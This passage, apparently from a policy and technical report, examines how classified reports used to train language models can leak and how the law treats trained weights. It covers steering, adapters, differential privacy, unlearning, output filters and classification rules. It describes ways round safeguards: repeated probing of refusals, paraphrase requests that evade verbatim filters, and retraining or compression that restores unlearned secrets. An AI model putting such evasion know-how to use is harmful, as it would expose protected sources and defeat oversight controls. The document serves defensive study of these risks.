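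*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steers a model's activations without any training. The method uses sample questions to compute a typical activation for each of five company departments. It then pushes the model's activations toward the user's department and away from the others, or refuses to answer if the activation is too far off. Restricted terms appeared at a rate below 1 percent, but 8 to 10 percent of attacks still succeeded. The researchers expect problems when departments' permissions overlap or a question combines information from several departments. They tested only single questions, not conversations.

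Neither study trained a model on secrets. In the PERMIT tests, the restricted details were in the prompt, and retrieval software could have left them out. These results don't show whether steering would also suppress facts stored in the weights.

### Separation and refusal compared

Mathematical separation keeps a secret out of the weights that a user can reach, while learned refusal leaves it there and relies on the model's behavior to protect it. An inspector can verify separation by checking the list of training files and the software that assigns adapters. The guarantee holds for a model of any size, so it should also apply to a classified model. DOMBA's mathematical limit also applies, but it protects a secret only if one of the two models never learned it.

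Testers can only check a model's refusals by asking it questions. Li and colleagues used about 730, and a model that passed them all could still fail as often as once in 240 questions, at the usual 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to questions like those in the test, and a patient insider would choose different ones and could keep trying. If each question had an independent 0.14 percent chance of getting through, an insider who asked 500 would have an even chance of at least one success. Anyone with the model's weights could also train it to stop refusing. The tests used models with at most 13 billion weights, and a much larger model could fail more or less often.

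The main advantage of refusal is that a single model can learn from the whole archive. An officer cleared for three compartments gets answers from one set of weights, instead of from three adapters that may not combine well. With a method that uses permission labels, an administrator can change someone's access by editing the label, without retraining. PERMIT can also give a user the permitted part of an answer and withhold the rest. Most employees are not trying to extract secrets, and a model that refuses 99.9 percent of the time would prevent most of the harm from the accidental disclosure that Mehta described.

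An agency could use both methods, with a separate adapter for each compartment and refusal training for each adapter. Separation would stop the Iraq analyst from reaching the Asian sources unless a clerk had put a report about them in the Iraq collection by mistake. Once the Iraq adapter had trained on that report, separation would no longer protect it, but refusal training would give some protection.

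## Limiting and removing what a model has memorized

When a clerk misfiles a report into a model's training data, the damage depends on how much of the report the model memorizes. Engineers can limit memorization by cleaning the data before training or by changing the training procedure. After training, they can only block answers that reveal the report or try to remove it from the model.

### Duplicates and names

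Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, so the easiest precaution is deduplication. Software finds documents that share long runs of words, and staff keep one from each matching group.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much removing duplicates could help in fine-tuning. They put the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of a model with 2 billion weights, varying the number of copies. Given the text that came before each one, the model supplied none of them when each had appeared once, 36 percent after five appearances, 90 percent after ten and 98 percent after fifty. Deleting nine of ten copies of a cable could therefore keep most users from getting its secrets just by asking. Some trace would probably remain, since the identifiers that appeared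 once in Tan and colleagues' test still left 4.5 bits each.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in training data. The same surely applies to an agent's name, especially one that appears repeatedly in differently worded reports, like the port engineer's.

Masking software finds names, phone numbers and grid references before training and replaces them with placeholders. If it finds every mention of a name, the model can't memorize that name, and no later measure is as effective. If it catches 95 percent of mentions and the engineer's name appears once in each of the forty reports, two of the forty mentions remain. The missed mentions will tend to be nicknames, misspellings and unusual transliterations.

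The choice of placeholder also affects what the model can learn about a source. If every name becomes "PERSON", the model can't learn that one man supplied forty reports, even though analysts may want it to. If his name always becomes "SOURCE 27", the model can learn that, but it can also combine details about his shifts and absences that together identify him.

### Differential privacy

Masking works only if someone knows in advance which words are secret. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every document, whatever it contains.

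Take two training collections, D and D′, that differ in a single report. Training involves chance, so either collection could produce many different models. Let S be any set of possible results, such as all the models that complete "six launchers are in Warehouse" with "14". Under the definition in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every S,

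Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, including the report doesn't change the probability of any result. At ε = 2, including it can make any result at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, plus δ, a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. The guarantee holds for a classified model of any size, even against a thief who has the weights.

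The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, makes two changes to the ordinary training step. It first computes a separate gradient *g* for each example, meaning the list of slopes ∂L/∂*w* for all the weights. If the gradient's length ‖*g*‖ exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to that length:

clip(*g*) = *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/C)

A report full of surprising names might have a gradient five times the limit, and the program would divide it by five. The program then adds up the clipped gradients of the batch and adds random noise to the total for each weight. The noise comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC. In the notation of Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, slightly simplified, the step is

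*w* ← *w* − η · (Σ clip(*g*) + noise)

The noise hides details peculiar to one example while preserving patterns that many examples share. VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, used batches of about 518,000 text sequences and a σ of about 0.61. One sequence could change the total by at most C across a billion weights combined, while the noise on each weight was typically about 0.61C. A pattern common to the whole batch, such as a rule of grammar, could change the total by as much as 518,000C.

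### VaultGemma and its successors

VaultGemma is a one-billion-weight model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens as its Gemma 2 models. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of the training data and found no exact matches and no near matches (continuations within 10 percent of the original). Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized a detectable amount.

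The loss in quality was large. VaultGemma answered 11 percent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6 percent. In *VaultGemma*, their announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put its usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

No larger model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, still gives VaultGemma as its example. It also reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented a procedure for fine-tuning on an organization's own data. Private fine-tuning is closer to what the Pentagon would need. The VaultGemma team objects that it leaves a model's original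 training data exposed, but this matters less to the Pentagon if that data came from the public internet and only the fine-tuning data is secret.

### A source who appears in many reports

The guarantee covers one document at a time and weakens quickly when several documents contain the same fact. Ganesh cites a standard result that a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one document becomes (*k*ε, *k* · e^(*k*ε) · δ) for a group of *k* documents. If ε = 2 per document, a fact found in five documents is protected only at ε = 10, and the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to about 22,000.

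How much that matters depends on how easily someone could guess the secret anyway. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that if an attacker could guess a secret with probability κ before using the model, the chance of extracting it in one guess is at most δ + e^ε · κ. For an eight-digit grid reference, κ is one in 100 million. For the name of one of 200 port employees, it is one in 200. Leaving out δ, which at VaultGemma's setting changes the first three rows only slightly, the limits are:

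| Documents containing the secret | ε for the group | Factor e^ε | Highest possible chance, grid reference | Highest possible chance, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 13.5 million | 3.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1 in 1.8 million | 27% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 4,500 | No useful limit |
| 40 | 80 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | No useful limit | No useful limit |

So five reports would still leave the location of the launchers fairly well protected, but not the name of the engineer. The Dravik report alone might take up two rows of the table because, at perhaps 1,500 tokens, it would fill more than one of VaultGemma's sequences. A name on both pages would then count twice.

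Ganesh derived a more exact calculation, but ε still grows at least in proportion to the number of documents, so it does not restore the guarantee. According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), restoring it for a person with *K* records takes *K* times the noise, which would be forty times as much for the engineer.

Sinha and McKenna recommend treating all of a person's data as one unit when the data clearly belong to particular people. This would be hard for an intelligence agency because some reports concern the engineer without naming him. Staff would also have to list every source and the reports each one contributed to, and that list would be among the agency's most sensitive documents.

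### What private training costs

These bounds describe the worst case, and actual attacks have been much less successful than the bounds allow. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for four models on 75,000 ordinary examples mixed with 800 secret addresses and phone numbers, each appearing one to fifty times. They trained each model three times without differential privacy and three times with it, at ε = 5 per example. They also tested how well the models could judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task where guessing gets about a third of the answers right.

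| Model | Secrets recovered, ordinary training | Secrets recovered, private training | Sentence test, ordinary training | Sentence test, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 34.6% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 45.7% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 7.3% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 5.4% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

For a secret that appeared fifty times, the formal bound is ε = 250, which is too weak to guarantee anything useful. Yet private training prevented the extraction of all such secrets, even when ten random answers were tried for each. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. It delayed extraction in two of the models, but in Gemma 3 it raised the share of secrets recovered from 62 to 83 percent among those that appeared fifty times. VaultGemma's own private training did not protect data added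 later, since ordinary fine-tuning still exposed 46 percent of the secrets that appeared fifty times.

The models were small and the attacks simple, so a foreign service with a list of suspects and access to token probabilities might do better. The privately trained models may also have avoided leaking the secrets because they learned very little overall. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the training data.

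Sinha and McKenna, by contrast, expect VaultGemma to be able to state facts that occur in many sequences. The two accounts are compatible because VaultGemma's very large batches let repeated facts stand out from the noise. A classified collection would be far smaller, so training on it would probably be closer to the GPT-2 experiment.

A privately trained model can also give wrong answers about what it has failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on recent Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. In its articles about AI, 32.9 percent of claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6 percent after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. An analyst who asked such a model about Dravik might get a confident answer that names the wrong warehouse. Private training could still help the Pentagon teach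 a model the format of a report or the jargon of a command, which thousands of documents share.

### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind compares the answer with the training documents and blocks any long run of identical words, even if the copying was accidental. Engineers can add this filter without retraining the model.

A filter that blocks only verbatim runs of training text lets paraphrases through. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes tests on GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had such a filter. The researchers got memorized code past it by asking for a different style, such as another convention for naming variables. Even without such a request, Copilot sometimes continued the beginning of a widely copied text with enough small changes to get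 past the filter.

In the same way, a filter that blocks "six launchers are in Warehouse 14" would let through "half a dozen launchers sit in the fourteenth warehouse", or the original sentence in French. Blocking the words "Warehouse 14" alone would catch more, but it would also block harmless answers, and a refusal would suggest that something is in the warehouse. Someone would also have to guard the list of blocked terms, because it would be a list of secrets.

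A second model can filter answers by their meaning instead of their wording. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested such a filter on AI agents whose secrets were in stored memories of earlier conversations, not in their weights. The filter reduced disclosure of sensitive connections but made the agents refuse more legitimate tasks, and the researchers had to specify what each answer was allowed to reveal. For a military model, the filter would need to know which compartments the user can access and which ones the information belongs to, but information in the weights isn't marked by compartment. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the filter.

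### Retraining without the document

Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the document. The certain way to do this is to delete the document and retrain from a point before the model saw it. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) calls this safe by definition. Retraining is impractical for a large commercial model built from scratch, but it takes much less compute for an adapter.

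Splitting the data further reduces the computation needed for retraining. For example, engineers could divide 10,000 reports into 20 groups of 500, train one adapter on each group and combine the adapters' predictions. To remove one report, they would retrain only that group's adapter, which takes about 5 percent of the work of retraining all 20. If they also saved snapshots during training, they could resume from the last one saved before training reached that report.

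How much retraining they avoid depends on how they sort the reports. If they scatter the engineer's forty reports at random, about 17 of the 20 groups will contain at least one, and removing his reports means retraining nearly every adapter. If they keep each source's reports together, they only have to retrain one. The drawback is that no adapter learns from the whole collection, and SecureLLM's combined adapters did poorly on questions that spanned several databases.

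### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. The most direct one runs the training step backwards on the unwanted document, raising the loss where training had lowered it:

*w* ← *w* + η · ∂L/∂*w*

Engineers usually train on other material at the same time to limit the damage to everything else the model has learned. Other methods train the model to refuse, or scramble the activations that the unwanted subject produces. These methods tend to suppress the visible signs of the data without removing its influence from the weights, according to *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026).

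Further training often brings back what was removed from a model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used three methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a model with 7 billion weights. After 200 steps of further training, with eight examples per step, the model had regained nearly all of its performance on biology questions. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of related examples fully restored the removed knowledge, and attacks aimed at biology also brought back forgotten material on computer security.

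Some of these tests are weaker evidence than they seem. *BLADE* (2026) reports that two leading methods became less effective after one pass of training on the forgotten data, but any model would learn something from that training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes a fairer comparison with a model that never saw the data but is given the same training. If the "unlearned" model recovers faster, its weights probably still held some of the data. The most telling result in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* is that, for the two older methods, training on general Wikipedia text was enough to restore the biology scores. That text could hardly have taught the model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

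Compression can undo unlearning without any further training. Engineers often round a model's weights to four bits each so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which a military unit in the field might need. Unlearning typically changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change, and a technician who compresses the model could restore a secret by accident. In an example from *FIT to Forget* (2026), a weight is 2.301235 in the original model and 2.412567 after unlearning, and both round to 2.2858.

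Several methods from 2026 resist compression better. In tests, *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept the forgotten material largely inaccessible after the model was compressed to four bits. With *RepSelect* (2026), neither compression nor training on 282 other documents raised the probability of the forgotten answers by more than 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on closely related data remained the strongest attack on every method in that comparison. Most of these tests removed a whole subject, such as hazardous biology, so they don't show whether a single report would be easier or harder to remove.

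Whiteout, a tool from Ha and colleagues, instead overwrites a fact with a false one. About ten invented examples taught a model a wrong birthday, email address or home address for a real person. In tests on models with 3 to 20 billion weights, the change survived compression of the model and attempts to make it relearn the original fact. But the tests assume an attacker who asks for a private detail about a known person, while a spy would start with the leaked phone calls and ask who made them. An intelligence agency that used Whiteout would also be planting falsehoods in a tool its own analysts rely on. If the invented name belonged to a real port worker, that person could be arrested.

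Proving that unlearning worked is also hard, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Ribero's test therefore checks whether the treated model is closer to the original or to one retrained without the data. Her team tried simplified versions of approximate unlearning methods, and only training on random labels passed. Nachez notes in *Machine unlearning* that nobody has yet validated the test on large language models.

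### After a misfiled report

Suppose a security officer learns that the Dravik report, including the paragraph about the phone tap, went into the Iraq collection a month ago and that an adapter has since been trained on it. The officer should first block access to the adapter for everyone who isn't cleared for that paragraph. Members of the phone-tap compartment could keep using it if they may also read the rest of the collection. Meanwhile, engineers would find every snapshot and compressed copy of the adapter, along with any later model trained from it or on its answers. They can do this only if the agency has kept a record of which files went into which training run.

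The conversation logs may matter more than the weights at this point. Someone cleared for the report should read every answer that touches on Dravik, its port or its employees, because a search for the report's exact words would miss a paraphrase. Any answer that revealed the secret is an ordinary spillage, with a known recipient and a document to recover.

Testers can then compare the adapter with a version from before the mistake, checking how highly each ranks the true warehouse and the engineer's name. A large difference would confirm that the adapter stored the secret, but a small one would not rule this out. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, the best statistical score ranked a secret that leaked above one that didn't in only 69 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance.

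The lasting remedy is to retrain from the original model or the last clean snapshot, without the report or anything that repeats its contents, and then destroy the contaminated weights as far as records law allows. If analysts need the adapter in the meantime, approximate unlearning and a filter would lower the risk of accidental disclosure. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* points out that an owner who controls the weights can repeat the unlearning after each update with little compute. The officer should still restrict the adapter as if it contained the whole report.

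If a copy has already left the agency's control, retraining won't change it. The officer would then have to warn the people who run the phone tap, so they can decide whether to shut the tap down and judge whether the engineer is in danger.

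## How classification and intelligence law apply to trained weights

An officer who restricts a contaminated adapter as if it contained the whole Dravik report is taking a sensible precaution, but no public American rule specifies how to classify trained weights. Officials have to work it out from rules written for documents. Separate intelligence laws that protect information about Americans apply to some training, whether or not the data is classified.

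### Derivative classification

A few hundred Pentagon officials have the authority to decide that information is secret in the first place. Everyone else who writes something based on that information does derivative classification. *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (ClearanceJobs, 2020) quotes the National Archives, which defines this as putting existing classified information into a new form, for instance by paraphrasing it, and giving the result the same markings as its sources. An officer's summary of the Dravik report is Secret if it mentions only the warehouse, but it is Top Secret and belongs to the compartment if it also mentions the engineer's phone.

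Under training material from the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, an employee may base a classification marking on a security classification guide (which lists the classified facts about a program and their levels), a contract's security form, or the source documents themselves, "not hearsay". An employee who uses several sources must attach a list of them. An employee who is unsure should choose the highest possible level and add the words "Classification Determination Pending".

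Federal marking rules in the eCFR require markings that leave no doubt about the level and duration of protection. If nobody can mark the material, the originator must give recipients written instructions for protecting it. A unit could therefore label a file of weights without marking each number in it, but deciding what the label should say is harder.

The definition of derivative classification seems broad enough to include weights. If an adapter can supply the engineer's name, training has put classified information into a new form. But much of what a model learns from secret reports, such as how to structure an assessment, is not secret. A human analyst who learned this the same way could use it in an unclassified memo, but nobody can reliably separate the skill from the secrets in a model's weights.

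### Marking the weights

Suppose a unit fine-tunes all the weights of an open model on 9,000 Secret reports and 1,000 Top Secret ones. It could mark the result Top Secret, as it would a binder holding all 10,000. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a contractor's article, takes this view, stating that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". Precision Federal's *Classified AI*, from another contractor, says that open models are unclassified when they arrive on a classified network, that versions fine-tuned on classified data become classified, and that a model registry enforces this. Both pages are marketing, so they are evidence of what contractors offer, not of what the government requires.

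Marking the weights at the highest level of any training file requires only an accurate list of those files, not a measurement of what the model memorized. But a single Top Secret report among 9,999 Secret ones would bar everyone with only a Secret clearance from using the model, even if the model had barely memorized that report. Users would also need access to every compartment that the reports came from. Classified documents also need declassification instructions, and a cautious official would keep the weights classified until the last of the 10,000 reports was declassified. Even the highest level can be too low, because a model may infer something more sensitive than any of its sources, such as the position of the sensor at Dravik.

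The unit could instead mark the weights according to what testers can extract from them. If months of probing produced nothing above Secret, the model would be marked Secret. There is some logic to this, since a summary is classified by what it contains, not by everything its author read. But nobody can read weights the way they read a summary, and failing to extract a secret doesn't prove that it is absent. The result also depends on the tester's access. Cooper and colleagues' model had memorized far more of *The Da Vinci Code* than a user could extract by asking, so weights that appear to be Secret when tested through prompts might yield Top Secret material to someone who steals the file.

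Northrop Grumman's training tells employees to carry forward the original classification decisions, so an engineer with a good test result would also lack the authority to lower the marking. An official with authority over the Top Secret sources would have to do it. Differential privacy could give that official a mathematical limit on leakage instead of a list of failed attacks. But no public rule sets how low ε must be for weights to take a lower marking than their data, and the limit is weak for a source who appears in many reports.

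Adapters avoid some of these problems. The unit could leave the open model unchanged, train one adapter on the Secret reports and another on the Top Secret ones, and mark each adapter at the highest level of its training data. The original model would remain unclassified, and people with Secret clearances could use it with the Secret adapter. At two bytes per weight, the Top Secret file for a model with 7 billion weights might be 80 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes.

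This separation ends if engineers merge the adapter into the model, which makes the new weights W + BA. Anyone who has them can download the original W, subtract it and recover the adapter's contribution BA, apart from small rounding errors. The merged model therefore needs the adapter's marking, and so does any computer that runs the model and adapter together. Separately marked adapters fit the public rules best, although combined adapters may perform poorly on questions that draw on both collections.

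The unit would also need to know who has authority over the trained model. OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes a panel on the US national laboratories, which have no shared vocabulary for assigning classification levels to information. The panel could not say who would own a model trained on several laboratories' classified data. The same question would arise whenever someone proposed to share or declassify an intelligence model trained on several agencies' reports.

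### Answers, and models trained on them

An analyst who copies a model's answer into a memo has to mark the memo on some basis. Retrieval software can list the passages it used, so the analyst can copy their markings, but a fine-tuned model has no such list. Northrop Grumman's training rules out hearsay as a basis for marking, and an answer that nobody can trace to a document is close to hearsay.

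The unit could mark every answer at the same classification level as the weights. That would protect memorized secrets, but even a note on how to format a memo would be marked Top Secret. A classification guide allows finer distinctions. If the guide lists the locations of coastal launchers as Secret, the analyst can mark an answer about Warehouse 14 as Secret without knowing which report the model learned it from. This works only for facts that the guide covers, and the analyst may not be allowed to read the guide for the phone-tap compartment. When the analyst is in doubt, the safest choice is to mark the answer at the highest level until someone determines its classification, but someone then has to make all those determinations.

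Engineers often train one model on another's answers, which is cheaper than having people write the examples. Suppose the unit has its Top Secret model write 50,000 examples to train an unclassified one. If an example paraphrases the Dravik report, the new model learns from classified information just as if the report had been in its training data. But if reviewers correctly find every example unclassified, the new model has only unclassified sources, and under the ordinary rule it would be unclassified.

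The new model's status then depends on how good the reviewers are. If 500 of the examples contain secrets and the reviewers catch 99 percent of them, five get through. The reviewers might also clear every example individually and miss what the examples reveal together, which is the problem classification by compilation addresses. Good records would at least show which models had learned from a classified one. A federal statute, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *USC 50 3334m*, calls for minimum standards for documenting the synthetic data used to train any model that an intelligence agency develops, buys or uses.

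### Official documents that mention AI or weights

ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees the classification system, issued the most recent public guidance on classified information and AI on 30 March 2026, thirteen days after O'Donnell's article. Notice 2026-01 (ISOO, 2026) prohibits staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to any environment not accredited for such information. It also advises agencies to involve their classification staff when deciding what an AI system may process.

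The notice distinguishes "open" AI systems, which may change their internal parameters in response to new information, from "closed" ones, which change only when developers or administrators modify them. The open category covers systems that learn from what people enter, but the notice has no instructions for classifying the changed parameters or the systems' answers. Its categories also fit language models poorly. It lists pre-trained models as closed systems, whose output is supposed to be largely predictable, but language models usually generate words partly at random.

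The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) says that when the department retires an AI system, staff should account for the model's data, weights and test results, because sensitive material could otherwise escape the department's control. This implies weights can hold sensitive information. But the guide is mostly advice, not policy, and it explicitly does not "delve into classification differences", except to say that systems handling compartmented intelligence must follow existing policies.

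Other parts of the guide could support marking a model by either the sources of its training data or its outputs. Under the guide, records of where the training data came from should help determine the resulting system's security category. Staff should also review a system's outputs at least every time they reauthorize it, and should consider changing its impact level. Both passages, though, concern the security category of a computer system, not the classification of the information in it. The guide also recommends storing models in a catalog where other teams can find and fine-tune them for new tasks. For a model trained on compartmented reports, that would conflict with need-to-know unless the catalog restricted access.

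Recent proposals in Congress mention weights mainly in connection with theft. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems, and a 2026 Senate bill on GovInfo would count their theft as a reportable incident. No rule on marking weights appears to be public, though the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon may have classified ones.

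### Rules that protect Americans' information

Intelligence agencies must also follow Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, and guidelines that the attorney general approves for each agency. These limit how an agency collects, keeps and shares information about US persons, meaning mainly citizens, permanent residents and American companies. They exist to protect privacy. Classification protects secrets, and the two can apply separately:

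| Training material | Secret? | Information about Americans? |
|---|---|---|
| The Dravik report, about a foreign engineer | Yes | No |
| Phone-location records of Americans, bought from a data broker | No | Yes |
| An intercepted call between a foreign official and an American | Yes | Yes |

Violating privacy rules and leaking secrets are separate risks. A model trained on the broker's records could break the privacy rules even if it never revealed a secret. If a model revealed the port engineer's name, it would endanger him, though no American's privacy would be affected.

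In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released interim guidance on how the privacy rules apply to large AI models. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, as *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). Under the guidance, buying a model does not generally count as collecting the personal information in its training data. It might count if the agency can access that data in its original form, including by reverse engineering the model, and has the authority and the intent to do so. Research on extracting training data suggests that this exception could apply in practice. For example, an agency that used such methods to extract Americans' personal details from a commercial chatbot could be collecting them.

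An agency that fine-tunes a model on information covered by its guidelines must follow those guidelines, including, "where applicable", the rules on use, querying, retention and dissemination. The same duty applies if the agency connects the model to a document store for retrieval. Before training on anything obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs electronic surveillance for intelligence inside the United States, the agency must coordinate with the Justice Department and the Director's office.

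The guidance treats prompts as database searches if an agency has fine-tuned the model on data collected under Executive Order 12333, so the order's rules for querying that data apply to them. If a prompt returns information the agency does not already hold, and someone copies, saves or uses it, the agency is presumed to have collected it. An analyst may find it hard to tell whether the agency already holds the information, because the model's answer doesn't show whether a fact came from the agency's files, came from the model's original training or was made up.

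The guidance also asks agencies to explore ways to mark Americans' information in a model's answers so that reviewers can trace it to the model and the activity that produced it. This proposal is for privacy oversight, but a similar system would help with classified answers. The guidance does not authorize an agency that trains a model on its intelligence to share that model with another agency. AI-Regulation.com's *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community* noted this gap at the time and expected clarification within months.

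### Feldman's argument

In *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), Yale law student Tal Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for trained models. He says the duties the guidance extends to weights were designed for databases, where officials can find, share or delete a single record. He uses the Pentagon's guidelines as an example.

Under those guidelines, the Pentagon may keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. Feldman writes that if the agency must later delete even one document that a model was trained on, it may have to discard the whole model, because only full retraining reliably removes the document's influence. The rules on dissemination limit the information to people who need it, so everyone who used the model would need permission to see the entire training set. An official who shares a large volume of unevaluated information must also certify that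 a smaller amount would not be enough, but an official cannot share only part of a model. Analysts must keep their searches narrow and justify them in writing. Feldman objects that a prompt makes the model generate text rather than retrieve a record, so it is not a search.

Feldman predicts that cautious agency lawyers will avoid in-house training. Agencies will instead buy commercial models they can't inspect, or rely on retrieval, which he considers legally safer but slower and perhaps less capable. Some fine-tuned models already run on classified networks. He cites Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open model that Scale AI fine-tuned on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides. But this material probably contains little personal information about Americans, so training on it would not be a hard case under the privacy rules.

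Feldman proposes a safe harbor that would exempt an agency from the database rules if it could show that its model had not memorized covered information, had passed rigorous adversarial testing and had a filter for personal details. Compliance would depend on what users see, not on what influenced the weights. In the longer term, he wants the attorney general's guidelines to distinguish storing a document from learning from it.

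The main weakness of the argument is that models do sometimes store records in the sense that matters for privacy. Feldman writes that a properly designed model cannot reproduce specific training records on demand, but the adapters in Tan and colleagues' test had a fair chance of reproducing random identifiers that appeared often in training. Feldman acknowledges that models can memorize training text and that no safeguard is perfect, although he thinks a combination of safeguards makes the risk small. The evidence for this is mixed, because private training can greatly reduce a model's ability and filters for exact wording miss paraphrases. A standard based only on what users see would also not protect against someone who steals the weights.

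The rules may also be more workable than Feldman suggests. To meet the five-year limit, an agency could train a separate adapter on each quarter's reports and delete each adapter when its oldest report expires. The agency would never need more than 20 adapters at a time, although no adapter would learn from the whole collection. The dissemination rule he objects to is close to the strict rule that Bhatt and colleagues recommend for companies.

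He is more persuasive about querying. An analyst who asks about a named woman in Ohio is looking for information about an American, whether the answer comes from an index or from a model's weights. An analyst who asks a fine-tuned model to shorten a paragraph is not searching for anyone, so requiring a written justification would be pointless. The guidance already points toward this distinction by suggesting that agencies consider what documentation to require for prompts designed to return information about US persons.

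A safe harbor with a published limit on memorization could therefore work for privacy law, which already balances risk against use. It would not settle how to classify a model, because an adapter trained on Top Secret reports could meet Feldman's conditions for Americans' data and still contain the name of a foreign source.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the defense acts

On 5 June 2026, President Trump changed the policy behind the guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds and replaces the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". Whether this includes the interim guidance is unclear. The interim guidance was closely tied to the Biden memorandum, because lawyers were to review the guidance every six months after the memorandum came out. But the guidance rests on Executive Order 12333 and the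 attorney general's guidelines, which the new memorandum does not mention. *AI Ethics*, a page on the intelligence community's website, lists the guidance among its AI documents, but the page may just be out of date.

Even if the interim guidance has lapsed, the executive order and the guidelines still bind the agencies. The agencies would have lost only the official explanation of how those rules apply to AI models, and would have to decide for themselves whether a prompt is a query. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

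The memorandum has no instructions for marking weights either, but it makes the question more urgent. It gave intelligence and defense leaders 120 days, until early October, to start exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected networks. Staff can't safely move a model between enclaves without knowing its classification. The memorandum's definition of an AI incident includes "spillage of AI systems", which was evidently meant to cover leaks of this kind. A classified annex was due within 90 days, along with a new policy on AI in national security systems. Either could contain rules for weights.

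Section 6602 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs intelligence agencies to share custom AI code, models and model weights where feasible, according to a summary in Carahsoft's *Intelligence Community Technology by Policy IAA FY26*. This makes weights an explicit subject of federal law, but the provision covers their reuse rather than their classification. The words "where feasible" presumably let agencies withhold weights trained on compartmented reports.

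The next section of the law extends the intelligence community's AI policies to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*. The policies would therefore cover an open model that the Pentagon downloads and fine-tunes, at least if an intelligence agency hosts it.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defense act and highlight a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's models and a committee on advanced AI. Section 1512 required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days. Legis1 describes the policy as covering poisoned data, jailbreaks and unauthorized access. Such a policy could easily include the handling of weights, but the published summaries mention no rule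 for classifying them.

### The classification pilot

Any rule the Pentagon chooses for weights will depend on the markings on the training documents, many of which are wrong. In August 2026, a Pentagon notice to industry described a largely manual classification system with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports the notice and the department's response, a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 5 October.

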